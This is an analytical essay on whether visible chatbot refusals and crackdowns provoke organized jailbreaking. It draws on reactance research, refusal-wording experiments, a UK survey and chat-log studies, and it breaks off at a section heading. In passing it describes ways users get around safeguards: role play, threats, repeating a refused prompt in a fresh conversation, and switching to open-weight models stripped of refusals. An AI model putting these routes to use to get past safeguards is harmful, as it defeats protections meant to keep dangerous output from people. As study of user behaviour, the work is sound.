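# Do Visible AI Safety Restrictions Provoke Organized Jailbreaking?

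## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

Companies that run AI chatbots train the underlying model to decline certain requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions, and often add further checks around the model. Measures that limit what a chatbot will produce are called safeguards, or guardrails. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines a request. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. The term comes from iPhone owners, who used it for removing Apple's restrictions from their phones.

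People began trading jailbreaks online almost as soon as ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and some of the groups they formed lasted for years. One explanation is that refusals, the publicity around them and attempts to shut the groups down encourage the jailbreaking that safeguards are supposed to stop. The alternative is that organized jailbreaking would have developed anyway, because people are curious, some want the blocked material, and the number of chatbot users has risen so fast.

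Some blocks come from a classifier, a separate AI system that reads prompts or answers and stops those it judges dangerous. Anthropic put classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry around Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. When a request set one off, an older model handled it and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said this affected under 5% of sessions. It knew that some of the requests would be harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of many probably innocent requests that the classifiers were set to stop so that fewer dangerous ones would slip past. It also grades jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets answers only to requests inside the margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a single dangerous behavior, and a universal one unlocks a wide range of them.

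An ordinary attempt to get around a refusal doesn't require a forum or accomplices. One respondent to a British survey was writing a book with a chatbot's help, and when it refused to write a gory scene, the respondent tried to get the scene anyway. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, count this as jailbreaking because they use the word for any attempt to overcome a system's built-in limits. But they doubt it is the right word, and suggest that "exploring a new technology" would suit most of their respondents better.

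### Four links

To get from that writer to an organized movement, four things have to happen.

A visible restriction has to make individuals want to get around it. A restriction is visible if users can see it in a refusal message, a published policy or press coverage. This link, provocation, depends on something like reactance, the psychologists' term for the urge to regain a freedom that one feels slipping away. Anger alone is not enough, because an angry user might as easily switch products or complain in public as write a jailbreak. In techtipsy's blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes how an AI coding assistant found a security flaw in the engineer's own product and how the assistant's safeguards then stopped the repair. The engineer is furious about the vendor's exemption procedure, which requires identity documents and takes days. But as a way around the safeguards,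 the engineer points to open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, and from which people have already stripped the refusals.

Then some of the people who want to get around the restriction have to form a jailbreaking community, which here means a lasting group with its own places and norms that makes, improves and shares jailbreaks. Most retries happen in a private chat window, and even sharing a jailbreak doesn't necessarily make someone part of a community. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced jailbreak prompts on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites to 803 accounts, 632 of which had shared only one.

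The group also has to reward success with status. One of the websites in that study let users vote on how well each jailbreak worked. Those votes may give status to people who post successful jailbreaks, but they also help visitors who just want one that works. If status motivates members, breaking a harder safeguard earns more of it, and the group can continue long after the irritation that started it has faded.

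Finally, the claim requires crackdowns to enlarge the group or harden it. A crackdown may be an account ban, a forum closure, a contract term or a government order. Reddit closed the forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak in December 2025, for example, and, more unusually, a US order took Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks in June 2026 after a report of a jailbreak. In the sociological theory of deviancy amplification, punishing and publicizing rule-breakers binds them together and produces more rule-breaking. Backfire, in which the activity or attention grows, is easy to confuse with displacement, in which members move elsewhere in the same or smaller numbers.

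Any of the four links can hold while another fails. Refusals could annoy millions of people who never join a group. Puzzle-solvers who were never annoyed by a refusal could still earn status on a forum for clever work. A ban could embitter a group that formed out of curiosity alone. Evidence for one link is therefore weak evidence for the whole chain, and much of the public argument shifts from one link to another.

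### The trivial sense and the causal sense

In one sense restrictions cause jailbreaking by definition, since without a restriction there is nothing to break. Shen and colleagues tested an early open model, Dolly, which gave forbidden answers about 86% of the time without a jailbreak, so no one needs a community to get those answers from it. But knowing this doesn't help a company decide how to word a refusal or whether to ban a forum.

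The causal claim is that making a restriction more visible or stricter leads to more organized circumvention than applying the same limit quietly. Testing this requires a comparison, and Anthropic came close to supplying one. Alongside its visible classifiers, Fable 5 launched with a hidden safeguard that reduced the model's usefulness for building frontier AI systems. Two days after the launch, the company was promising to make it visible. Its explanation, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, was that "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust".

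One difficulty in testing the claim is that users learn from a refusal message that their attempt failed, so they can change the wording and try again. If jailbreaks increase after a safeguard becomes visible, this feedback could explain the rise even if users don't resent the safeguard.

Users also notice quiet limits. They found the hidden safeguard in the model's technical documentation, and Gizmodo reported "unusual displays of user outrage". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that many users found the visible safeguards too broad as well. With the hidden one, people may have resented the concealment more than the limit. "The same limit applied quietly" is therefore a fair comparison only while nobody notices the limit. In this case, the outraged users complained, and their complaints worked.

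### Rival explanations

The simplest rival explanation is demand for the blocked content. Someone who wants erotic fiction or working malware wanted it before the refusal, and the refusal is only an obstacle. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it expected determined attacks from people who could make money from cyberattacks, a motive that doesn't depend on how the company words its messages. If demand is the main driver, people should gradually stop jailbreaking restricted models once an unrestricted one offers them the same content.

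Curiosity is harder to separate from provocation. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, entertainment, testing boundaries and wanting particular information were about equally common as motives. Some curiosity is about the technology's novelty and should fade as people get used to it, but some comes from the prohibition itself. If visible limits make people curious and those people then organize, the causal claim holds even if nobody felt they were losing a freedom. Some jailbreaking has little to do with either curiosity or provocation. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) proposes it as a way for social media users to expose accounts that they suspect of being run by a language model. These users are targeting the bot's operator and may have no objection to the safeguards.

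Commercial promotion can generate forum activity even when users have no grievance. The clearest figures come from a related setting, Reddit forums about software that makes fake nude images of people. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that 1,543 of the 17,386 users on six such forums had named a commercial app, and that 1,021 of those had also posted a referral link to one. The average promoter posted such links only 2.4 times. To an outsider, these posts look like enthusiasm. They were far from all of the traffic, since more than nine in ten users never mentioned a commercial app, and these forums are not about jailbreaking. But Shen and colleagues note that underground services were already using jailbreak prompts in 2023, so a commercial motive exists in jailbreaking too.

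The last rival is growth in the number of users, which needs no motive at all.

### A worked example

Suppose that everyone who meets a refusal either gives up or tries once to get around it. Then, over a month:

attempts = users × share refused × share of those who try again

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Case | Users | Share refused | Share who try again | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
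| Starting point | 1,000,000 | 5% | 20% | 10,000 |
| Twice as many users | 2,000,000 | 5% | 20% | 20,000 |
| Stricter safeguards | 1,000,000 | 10% | 20% | 20,000 |
| Provoked users | 1,000,000 | 5% | 40% | 20,000 |

Jailbreak attempts double when the number of users doubles, even though each user is as likely as before to respond to a refusal with an attempt. They also double, from the same starting point, when the safeguards catch twice as many requests, because more people are refused and a fifth of them still try to get around the refusal. Refusals become more provoking only in the last row. An observer who saw only the total would find 20,000 attempts in all three cases.

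The British survey provides real figures of this kind. Of 834 regular chatbot users who answered the question in mid-2024, 351 (42%) had met a refusal at least once, and 231 of those (66%) had at some point tried to get the refused output anyway. These figures cover people's whole time as users, so they can't be put directly into a monthly formula. The 66% also doesn't measure provocation. Like the writer with the gory scene, people may have wanted the output before the chatbot refused it. To show provocation, a study would have to find that people want something more after a refusal than before it, or that the 66% changes when the same limit comes with a different message.

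A company can change the middle term, the share refused, overnight. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%. If all refusals in the invented starting case fell by that much, the share refused would drop to 0.75%, leaving 1,500 attempts if the last term, the share who try again, stayed the same. But that share might change too. If a company stops blocking students and doctors, a larger proportion of the people it still blocks will be set on getting something dangerous, so the share who try again could rise even as resentment fell. A change in that share is therefore only suggestive evidence unless the same sort of people are being refused before and after.

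The formula leaves out people who try a jailbreak before the model has refused them anything. It also leaves out organization. Thousands of people can use a prompt that one person posts, so a community may have more effect on how many attempts succeed than on how many people make them.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Experiments can help test whether visible restrictions provoke people. If researchers randomly assign people to see the same limit presented in different ways, they can attribute differences in behavior to the presentation. However, an hour-long experiment cannot show a community forming, and many experiments measure what people want rather than what they do. Trials of gentler refusals address the practical question more directly, as long as the limit itself stays the same.

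Researchers can get the terms of the formula from surveys and chat logs. Surveys also cover motives, but only as people remember and choose to report them. Logs record what a user typed after a refusal, but usually within one product, and they seldom show whether the user thought of a prompt or found it on a forum.

The best sources on gathering and status are interviews and ethnographies, in which a researcher spends long periods among a group's members. They can show how newcomers learn, whom members admire and how they talk about the companies. They cannot give rates, because they leave out people who gave up after a refusal. The main test of hardening is what happens after crackdowns, in AI and elsewhere. A useful study has to follow people after a shutdown and compare them with a similar group that nobody shut down. Otherwise, if the same people moved from one forum to another, researchers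 could mistake the move for success or backfire, depending on which forum they looked at.

Measurements of forums show how large jailbreaking communities are and how long they last. News reports most often cite the number of members. r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it in 2023, and over 229,000 by the time Reddit closed it, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). This seventeenfold rise is consistent with provocation, but equally consistent with demand, curiosity and the growth of chatbots.

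Membership is also a poor measure of activity, because joining takes one click and people who lose interest rarely leave. Sherwood News' *Subpar* described the general forum r/ChatGPT as emptying out while its membership, at 2.8 million, was still growing, though more slowly. When Reddit banned some 2,000 forums in June 2020, Fortune (2020) reported, the company acknowledged that the vast majority were inactive and that only 200 had more than ten daily users. On r/ChatGPTJailbreak itself, the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected came from 183 accounts, little more than 1% of the membership. That count leaves out silent members, who may copy a prompt and use it every day. Forum statistics could test provocation if researchers compared the number of active contributors with the number of people who had met a refusal, before and after a company changed how openly it announced a limit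 but kept the limit the same.

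## Reactance theory and experiments on forbidden things

Long before chatbots existed, psychologists were studying the first link, whether a visible restriction makes people want to get around it. Jack Brehm named this response "reactance" in *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966). He argued that people believe they are free to do certain things and want to defend a freedom when someone threatens it.

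### How the theory works

*When Visual Communication Backfires* (2025), a study of climate messages aimed at Swiss residents, describes reactance theory in four steps. First, a person believes they have a particular freedom. Second, something threatens it, and a threat is anything that makes the freedom harder to use, including an attempt at persuasion. Third, the threat produces reactance, a state of arousal directed at getting the freedom back. Fourth, the person tries to restore the freedom.

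People can restore a freedom most directly by doing the forbidden thing. They can also do something similar, such as smoking more after a ban on drugs, or recover a sense of freedom through people like themselves, according to *Analysis and Psychoeducational Implications of the Behavior Factor During the COVID-19 Emergency*. So a chatbot user who gets a refusal might settle for a screenshot of someone else's jailbreak. *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions* also describes people arguing back, disparaging whoever imposed the limit and finding the forbidden thing more attractive.

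The theory also holds that people feel reactance only over freedoms they thought they had. A novelist whose chatbot wrote violent scenes last month and refuses them today has lost such a freedom, while someone who never expected a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent loses nothing when it declines. The theory therefore predicts more reactance when a company tightens the limits on an existing product than when it launches a new one with the same limits.

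Brehm expected reactance to grow with the importance of the freedom and with the number of freedoms at stake. *Don't touch that dial*, a study of smart thermostats, notes that he thought reactance unlikely when people know that a loss is temporary and exceptional. The study also cites evidence that illegitimate demands provoke a stronger immediate response than legitimate ones, and describes an experiment in which people showed less reactance to a voice-controlled television's mistake when they could see that it had misheard them. On this reasoning, people should have reacted more strongly when Anthropic knowingly blocked harmless requests on Fable 5 than when it blocked dangerous ones, because those who made harmless requests had good reason to think the block unfair.

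### Measuring anger and negative thoughts

Brehm thought researchers could only infer reactance from its effects. Dillard and Shen (2005), in *On the Nature of Reactance and Its Role in Persuasive Health Communication*, proposed measuring it as a combination of anger and negative thoughts. They ran two parallel studies, one with messages promoting flossing and one with messages urging students to drink less. Threatening wording and a personality prone to reactance both affected participants' attitudes and intentions, and the combined measure of anger and negative thoughts accounted for the whole effect.

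Questionnaires of this kind are now standard. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a randomized trial with 4,013 participants, measured threat with Dillard and Shen's items, such as "The message tried to make a decision for me". It measured reactance by asking how irritated, annoyed, aggravated or angry the message made people, and whether their thoughts while watching were mostly unfavorable. Rains (2013), in *The Nature of Psychological Reactance Revisited*, pooled 20 studies and found that anger and negative thoughts together described reactance better than either alone.

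Controlling language raises these scores slightly. *Message effects on psychological reactance*, a set of meta-analyses covering 33 studies from 2005 to 2024, compared wording that strongly threatened people's freedom with milder wording. The stronger wording was associated with more anger (r = .21), more negative thoughts (r = .17) and more reactance overall (r = .20). Assuming two equal groups and bell-shaped scores, a correlation of .20 means that a random reader of the controlling message would report more reactance than a random reader of the mild one about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 if the wording made no difference.

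It is less clear how people respond once they feel reactance. Earlier studies disagree about how it affects persuasion, according to *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of health messages covering 10,658 participants.

Prohibitions may make people feel more restricted than commands do. *Taming the white bear* describes a pilot study in which Ward, Chin and colleagues gave candy to 181 students. Students told "Do not eat the candy" rated the restriction on their freedom at 6.81 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.80 for students given no instruction. An order to eat the candy had no such effect on how free students felt to eat other things. But the scale measured only how restricted students felt, which does not show whether they would disobey and eat the candy.

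### Bans, signs and warning labels

The classic experiments mostly tested whether people want a thing more once they can't have it. In an early experiment by Brehm and colleagues, participants were choosing a record as a gift. They rated a record as much more desirable after learning that they could no longer choose it.

Miami's ban on phosphate detergents in the early 1970s allowed a test of reactance theory outside the laboratory, because Tampa, also in Florida, had no such ban. Mazis (1975), in *Antipollution Measures and Psychological Reactance Theory*, compared housewives in the two cities and found that those in Miami thought more highly of phosphate detergents. Robert Cialdini's book *Influence* (1984) describes Miami residents who got around the ban by hoarding the old detergents or smuggling them in from neighboring counties.

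Reactance is only one possible explanation. Miami's housewives had to use the replacement detergents, and if those cleaned less well, experience alone would have raised their opinion of phosphates. The smugglers may also have wanted phosphates because they cleaned better, not because they were banned. Comparing two cities can't rule out these explanations. The same problem arises with chatbot users who wanted the blocked content all along.

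In *American Graffiti*, Pennebaker and Sanders (1976) came closer to the comparison needed to test the causal claim, because they kept the rule the same and varied how forcefully they stated it. They put placards in university washrooms, some flatly forbidding writing on the walls and others politely asking people not to. Each placard also carried the name of either a campus police chief or a minor grounds official. People wrote more graffiti on the stern placards and on those with the police chief's name.

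Pennebaker and Sanders's experiment resembles jailbreaking more than the other classic experiments do, because it counted actual rule-breaking by people who were alone, unlikely to get caught and looking straight at the rule. Reactance may not explain the whole result, though. An order from a police chief is also a better target for a joke than a polite request, and people could infer from a stern sign that many others have been writing on the walls.

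Censorship can change people's opinions as well as their desire for the censored material. Worchel, Arnold and Baker (1975), in *The Effects of Censorship on Attitude Change*, told students at the University of North Carolina about a ban on a speech opposing mixed dormitories. The students became more opposed to mixed dormitories without hearing the speech. They may have resented the ban or assumed that a speech worth banning must contain a good argument.

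Warnings can attract people even when they don't block anything. In *Forbidden Fruit Versus Tainted Fruit* (1996), Bushman and Stack tested whether warning labels put people off violent television or made it more tempting. They found that warnings increased interest. In *Age and Violent-Content Labels Make Video Games Forbidden Fruits for Youth* (2009), Bijvank and colleagues had 310 Dutch children aged 7 to 17 rate games from descriptions with various labels. Restrictive age labels and violence labels both made the games more attractive, even to the youngest children.

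Labels carry information, though. A boy who likes violent games can use the label to choose one, even if he has no urge to defy anyone. A refusal provides much less information. It may suggest that the model could have answered, but users can't tell from it whether the answer would have been any good.

### When people accept a restriction

A second body of research finds that people often talk themselves into liking limits they have to live with, which psychologists call rationalization. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) proposed that whether people react against a restriction or rationalize it depends on whether it is absolute, meaning complete, certain and permanent. A restriction is nonabsolute if it exempts some people, still needs approval, might be repealed or is difficult to enforce.

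In their first study, 76 students read that experts thought lower city speed limits would improve safety. One group read nothing more. A second group read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if most officials voted for it, which they probably would. The students then rated how much they supported lower limits and how much the change would annoy them.

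Students for whom the law was certain favored lower limits more than the first group did, and students for whom it was only probable favored them less. The second difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .06). Both effects appeared only among students who drove often (standardized effects of 0.41 and −0.40).

The students might have thought better of the law when it was certain to pass because it then seemed less controversial. To rule this out, the second study gave 258 Americans similar information about a ban on using a cell phone while driving, but told half of them that it concerned India. If participants were only using the information to judge whether the ban was a good idea, it should have affected those told about India too, but it didn't.

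Participants attached less importance to using a phone while driving when the American ban was certain, and more when it was uncertain. It made no difference whether officials had a very small or a reasonable chance of voting the ban down. Laurin explained in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With* that fighting a restriction that can't be changed is pointless, but "if there's a chance I can beat it", wanting the thing more motivates people to fight.

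The experiments are small, with about 32 people in each of the second study's eight groups, and they recorded only opinions. *Turning Restriction Into Change*, a later test, compared a voluntary environmental initiative with two mandatory versions, one of them absolute. Reactance averaged 2.13 for the voluntary version and 2.28 and 2.51 for the mandatory ones. With about 110 participants, neither difference was statistically significant. Neither mandatory version lowered reactance, although rationalization might have led one to expect that they would.

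Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013) found in *Response to restrictive policies* that people reacted favorably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when something did but they had little mental capacity to spare. A refusal message draws attention to the restriction every time it appears. A safeguard that silently weakens an answer avoids this until someone notices, as users did with the hidden limit in Fable 5.

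### Safeguards that people know can fail

The 2012 definition of a nonabsolute restriction covers rules that are hard to enforce, but the experiments varied only the chance that a law would pass. Applying the result to chatbots is therefore an extrapolation, though it leads to some fairly definite predictions.

To anyone who follows news about jailbreaks, a chatbot's safeguards are plainly nonabsolute, because someone has broken them before and will probably do so again. Users can also switch to open-weight models, so one company can't make a restriction absolute by itself, however good its classifiers are. Laurin and colleagues make a similar observation about the record experiment, where participants who missed out on a record could still have bought it.

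If a user who has never heard of jailbreaking takes a refusal as final, the theory predicts rationalization, meaning that the user will decide they didn't much want the answer anyway. This prediction applies only to people who care about the request, just as the speed limit affected only the attitudes of frequent drivers. Two users could therefore react to the same refusal in opposite ways because only one of them had seen a jailbreak on Reddit.

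Partial improvements to safeguards might do little to reduce reactance. In the second study, a ban that was very likely to pass provoked about as much reactance as one that was only somewhat likely to pass. If safeguards work the same way, a company that cut successful jailbreaks from one attempt in ten to one in a thousand would prevent a lot of dangerous output, but its users would be no less reactant as long as they kept hearing about the successes. Reactance would then depend more on publicity about jailbreaks than on the strictness of the rules.

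A simpler explanation predicts much of the same behavior. People try things that might work, even if forbidding an answer doesn't make them want it more. The table compares the two explanations for a user who already wanted the answer.

| What the user believes | If reactance and rationalization drive behavior | If people only weigh their chances |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can break the safeguard | Wants the answer less and doesn't try | Wants it as much as before but doesn't try |
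| It breaks occasionally | Wants the answer more and may try | Wants it as much as before and seldom tries |
| It breaks often | Wants the answer more, though no more than if it broke occasionally, and may try | Wants it as much as before and often tries |

Both explanations predict more attempts on a breakable safeguard than on an unbreakable one, so researchers can't easily tell them apart by counting attempts. They would also have to ask people how much they want the blocked answer, before and after telling them that others have obtained it.

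### Experiments with chatbots

*Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) used questions drawn from Dillard's work to measure reactance to a chatbot. Its 158 participants imagined that they were about to ignore sensible advice, for example by ordering fast food after a diagnosis of high blood pressure, and told the chatbot their plan. One version of the chatbot flatly told them what they should and should not do. Another politely suggested an alternative. A third seemed to reveal its disapproval by accident and then corrected itself.

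Anger averaged 2.45 on a seven-point scale after the flat reply, 2.39 after the slip and 1.73 after the polite suggestion. Ratings of the threat to freedom were 2.75, 2.83 and 2.00, respectively. Tone made a clear difference, but even the flat reply left average anger near the bottom of the scale. Participants could also ignore the chatbot, because it only gave advice and could not withhold the burger.

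Studies of actual refusals have mostly measured frustration and satisfaction. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester et al., 2024) compared four styles of refusal in two studies, one on technical limits and one on policy restrictions. Participants found brief refusals without a reason the most frustrating and the least useful and appropriate. They generally liked refusals that diverted them to something else. The results on brief refusals describe a style that was common at the time. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected 144 unexplained refusals from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and found that 72% were identical. Newer models vary their wording more and tend to give reasons.

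*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, in which 480 participants each rated eight exchanges with a chatbot, playing an innocent user in half and a malicious one in the rest. For example, a humorist might ask for classic jokes for a coffee-table book, while a malicious user might want the same jokes to offend people. The chatbot refused outright, refused with an explanation, offered a safer topic, complied partially or complied in full. Participants liked full compliance best. Partial compliance came next, and it lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as an outright refusal did.

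The researchers used "partial compliance" to mean a deliberately vague answer that addresses the subject without usable details and never mentions a refusal. This part of the experiment therefore changed both the visibility of the restriction and its tone. People may like a vague answer because it treats them with more respect, or because they don't realize that the chatbot has withheld anything. In the second case, they might stop liking it if they found out. Participants also received some general information that an outright refusal would not have given them, so the study can't isolate the effect of wording.

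One of its results fits poorly with the idea that unfair restrictions provoke the most reactance. After adjusting for whether the chatbot's response suited the user's motive, participants playing malicious users reacted more negatively to a justified refusal than those playing innocent users did to a mistaken one. However, the researchers couldn't check whether participants stayed in character, and real malicious users may expect refusals and take them less personally.

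Explanations for refusals also seem to lose their effect with repetition. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 questions with answers from an AI system that refused none, two or four of them. Some of the refusals gave a reason, such as conflicting information. With two refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant.

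The system in that experiment said it was unable to answer and didn't forbid anything, but participants still disliked the refusals. They even preferred false answers to refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. Some of the annoyance at a safety refusal must therefore come from not getting an answer, so a low satisfaction score can't show that a user felt a threat to their freedom.

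### From annoyance to attempts

None of these four chatbot experiments counted attempts to get around a refusal. Annoyance is a poor substitute for that count, since people may find a gentler refusal more pleasant and still try to get around it. Cox and colleagues cite research by Johnson and colleagues on turning down a friend's request, which found that softening the refusal with words such as "could" and "should" made it seem polite but didn't necessarily stop people from asking again.

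Chat logs record what people type after a refusal, although nobody assigned the refusals at random. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) analyzes requests for stories in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. Among sensitive prompts, 17% of those that followed a refusal repeated the previous text within two hours, compared with 8% of those that followed an answer. The study compares the same users in both situations, so the difference doesn't merely reflect a stubborn minority who meet more refusals.

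Refusals were thus associated with more persistence, but persistence sometimes worked. For the average user, about 36% of repeated requests were not refused. Among users who tried both, repeating the request in a new conversation worked 28% of the time, compared with 7% in the same conversation. Users who noticed this would have a practical reason to try again, whether or not the refusal had annoyed them.

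There is also some evidence against provocation in the same logs. Deshmukh and colleagues grouped similar prompts into trees that show how a user revised a request. Of the first jailbreak prompts in these trees, 83.1% were also the tree's opening prompt. The researchers conclude that users typically jailbreak from the start instead of in reaction to a refusal. Their method may exaggerate this, because they left out prompts of fewer than 20 words and grouped the rest by overlapping text. If a chatbot refused a short request and the user then pasted it below a long jailbreak, the short request could be missing from the tree, and the jailbreak would appear to be the opening prompt. Users may also have learned to open with a jailbreak after refusals of quite different stories.

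Researchers testing refusal wording could get closer to an answer by letting users keep typing after the refusal and counting how many reword the request, how many look for a jailbreak and how many give up.

Nahar and colleagues' participants typically finished in under 17 minutes, and those in the experiment by Cox and colleagues took about eight. They worked alone and had no reason to come back, so their answers can't show whether reactance lasts long enough to bring someone to a forum, or persists there for months.

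Losing a freedom can lead to collective action. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) uses reactance research to study #Keep4o, a campaign by users who objected to losing GPT-4o. They had lost something they used and valued, as Brehm's theory requires, and they organized to protest. Jailbreaking communities might form in a similar way. But the theory also allows that people may recover their sense of freedom by watching others like them break a rule, so a forum full of successful jailbreaks could leave many readers with less urge to write their own.

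## Surveys and chat logs: how many ordinary users try, and why

The most detailed figures from outside the laboratory on how many people try to get past a refusal come from the British survey by Grosse and Ebert. In June and July 2024, they used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to screen 3,270 adults who closely matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. They invited those who used a chatbot at least once a week to fill in a longer questionnaire. After removing people who failed a quality check, turned out not to use chatbots or answered implausibly fast, they had 906 regular users.

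The survey questions avoid the word "jailbreak". Respondents first said whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused to answer a question or do a task. Those who said yes were asked whether they had ever tried to make it produce something it had at first refused, and only those who had tried were asked why.

| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Adults screened | 3,270 |
| Used a chatbot at least weekly | 1,166 |
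| Regular users in the final sample | 906 |
| Answered the question about refusals | 834 |
| Had met a refusal | 351 |
| Had tried to get the refused output | 231 |

About 28% of the regular users who answered had tried to get around a refusal. Regular users made up 36% of the adults screened. If those who dropped out resembled those who stayed, about one British adult in ten had tried by mid-2024. That is several million people in one country, far more than the 229,000 members r/ChatGPTJailbreak had worldwide when it closed, so the great majority of people who try must do so without joining such a forum.

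Of the 231 respondents who said they had tried, 114 had done so only once. The other 117 chose "frequently", which was the only other way to say yes, so someone who had tried three times had no accurate answer.

### Stated motives

Grosse and Ebert listed three motives and left a space for others. Of the 231 people, 121 chose entertainment, 129 chose exploring the chatbot's capabilities or boundaries, and 120 chose obtaining particular information, so slightly more than half chose each one. Sixty-five people named two motives and 38 named all three. These totals imply that about 126 named only one, although the paper reports 191.

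Demand for blocked content can't be the whole explanation, since 111 of the 231 respondents did not say they were after particular information. Someone who jailbreaks to test boundaries would have little use for an unrestricted model, which has few boundaries to test. But demand could still be the main reason for the other 120.

The survey is weakest on defiance, the motive that matters most for the provocation argument. The first draft of the questionnaire listed only two motives, and Grosse and Ebert added boundary-testing after pilot volunteers suggested it. The final list had no option for annoyance or objection to the rules. Two people wrote in their own reasons. One was the writer with the gory scene, and the other said the chatbot had misunderstood an innocent request. The second answer sounds a little like reactance to an unfair restriction, though it might equally come from someone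 patiently correcting a mistake. The small number of write-in answers doesn't prove that defiance is rare, because people tend to choose from the listed options. Some defiant users may also have ticked "explore boundaries", which fits both curiosity and a dislike of being told no.

Of 520 men, 168 (32%) had tried jailbreaking, compared with 60 of 380 women (16%). Grosse and Ebert don't report how many men and women had met a refusal, so men may simply have asked for more things that chatbots refuse. Age made no significant difference. Very new and very long-standing users were more likely to have tried than those in between. Long-standing users had more time to try, but the result for newcomers fits the idea that people test a technology while it is new to them. None of these characteristics reliably predicted jailbreaking when Grosse and Ebert considered them together.

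The order of the questions also affects the count. People who had never met a refusal skipped the question about trying, so the survey misses anyone whose first prompt was a jailbreak that worked. There may be many of them, since Deshmukh and colleagues found that WildChat users who jailbroke typically did so from the start. The survey also overcounts by including people who only reworded a harmless question after a mistaken refusal, and nobody knows which error is larger.

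### Growth since 2024

There seems to be no newer survey that asks a representative sample the same questions. The number of users has certainly grown. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), about half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, although Pew worded the question differently in 2024. If users had kept meeting refusals and trying again at the same rates, that growth alone would have produced about 50% more attempts.

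A small survey in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) found that 66.3% of 95 respondents had been refused a request they thought was legitimate. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, 42% had met a refusal of any kind. The newer sample is too small to show that refusals have become more common, and its figure doesn't measure how many people tried to get around a refusal.

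### What users do next

Chat logs don't depend on users' memories, but people who meet refusals usually make different requests from people who don't. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, reduces this problem by comparing what users do next after sending nearly identical prompts to the same model, when one was refused and the other was answered. Because chatbot output is partly random, this comes close to an experiment in which chance decides who gets the refusal.

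Kireyev applied this method to 15 models, using risky prompts from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of conversations. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset that gave reasonably precise results, a refusal made users 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points less likely to send another message. In the other six, it had no clear effect. Refusals therefore seem to discourage more users from continuing a conversation than they prompt to continue.

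However, a user who abandons a conversation may still be pursuing the request. Repeating a refused prompt works better in a new conversation, and Kireyev's method would count a user who did that as having left.

Users who stayed after a refusal mostly kept trying to get an answer. Kireyev used an AI model to classify the 3,046 messages that users sent after a refusal. Of the non-blank messages, 58% repeated or reworded the request, and another 20% used jailbreak tactics such as role play, manipulation or threats. Only 6.5% of messages that followed an answer used such tactics.

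The jump from 6.5% to 20% exaggerates the effect, because fewer people write again after a refusal. In the seven cases with a clear effect, Kireyev's figures imply that a refusal cut the proportion of users who wrote again by between a quarter and a half. If it halved the number, and everyone would have written again after an answer, jailbreak tactics would follow 10 of every 100 refusals, compared with 6.5 of every 100 answers. That is still an increase of about half. But Kireyev matched messages by prompt in the main analysis and did not do so for the classified messages. People whose requests draw refusals may be more likely to use jailbreak tactics anyway, so this rough calculation can't show that the refusal provoked them.

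Users appeared more likely to write again after a refusal only with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. The estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect, and it shrank from 8.2 to 1.9 percentage points when Kireyev compared only conversations by different users. The extra messages came largely from people who used the service repeatedly and kept asking until the model gave them something else. Such heavy users can make refusals appear to provoke users in chat logs even if most people give up.

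Users became less likely to leave after a refusal over three successive versions of GPT-4, released between March 2023 and January 2024. The share of conversations that continued fell by 17.4 percentage points after a refusal with the first version, 13.4 with the second and 9.8 with the third. Users may have learned that refusals were worth challenging, or the refusals may have become less final. The people using each version also differed, so the trend alone can't show why this happened.

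Some persistence has little to do with refusals. Deshmukh and colleagues compared how often the same users revised explicit story prompts (sexual, fetish and body-humor content) and other story prompts. The sets of related prompts were 1.78 times as large for explicit stories. Models refused 23% of explicit prompts and only 1.9% of the others, but explicit sets were still 1.54 times as large among sets without a single refusal. These users seem to have kept going because they wanted more of the material, as the demand explanation predicts.

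WildChat probably overstates how common such interests are. Deshmukh and colleagues suggest that its anonymity may have attracted people who wanted to send forbidden prompts discreetly. Kireyev also warns that the users in both collections tend to be enthusiasts and testers.

### Two million conversations

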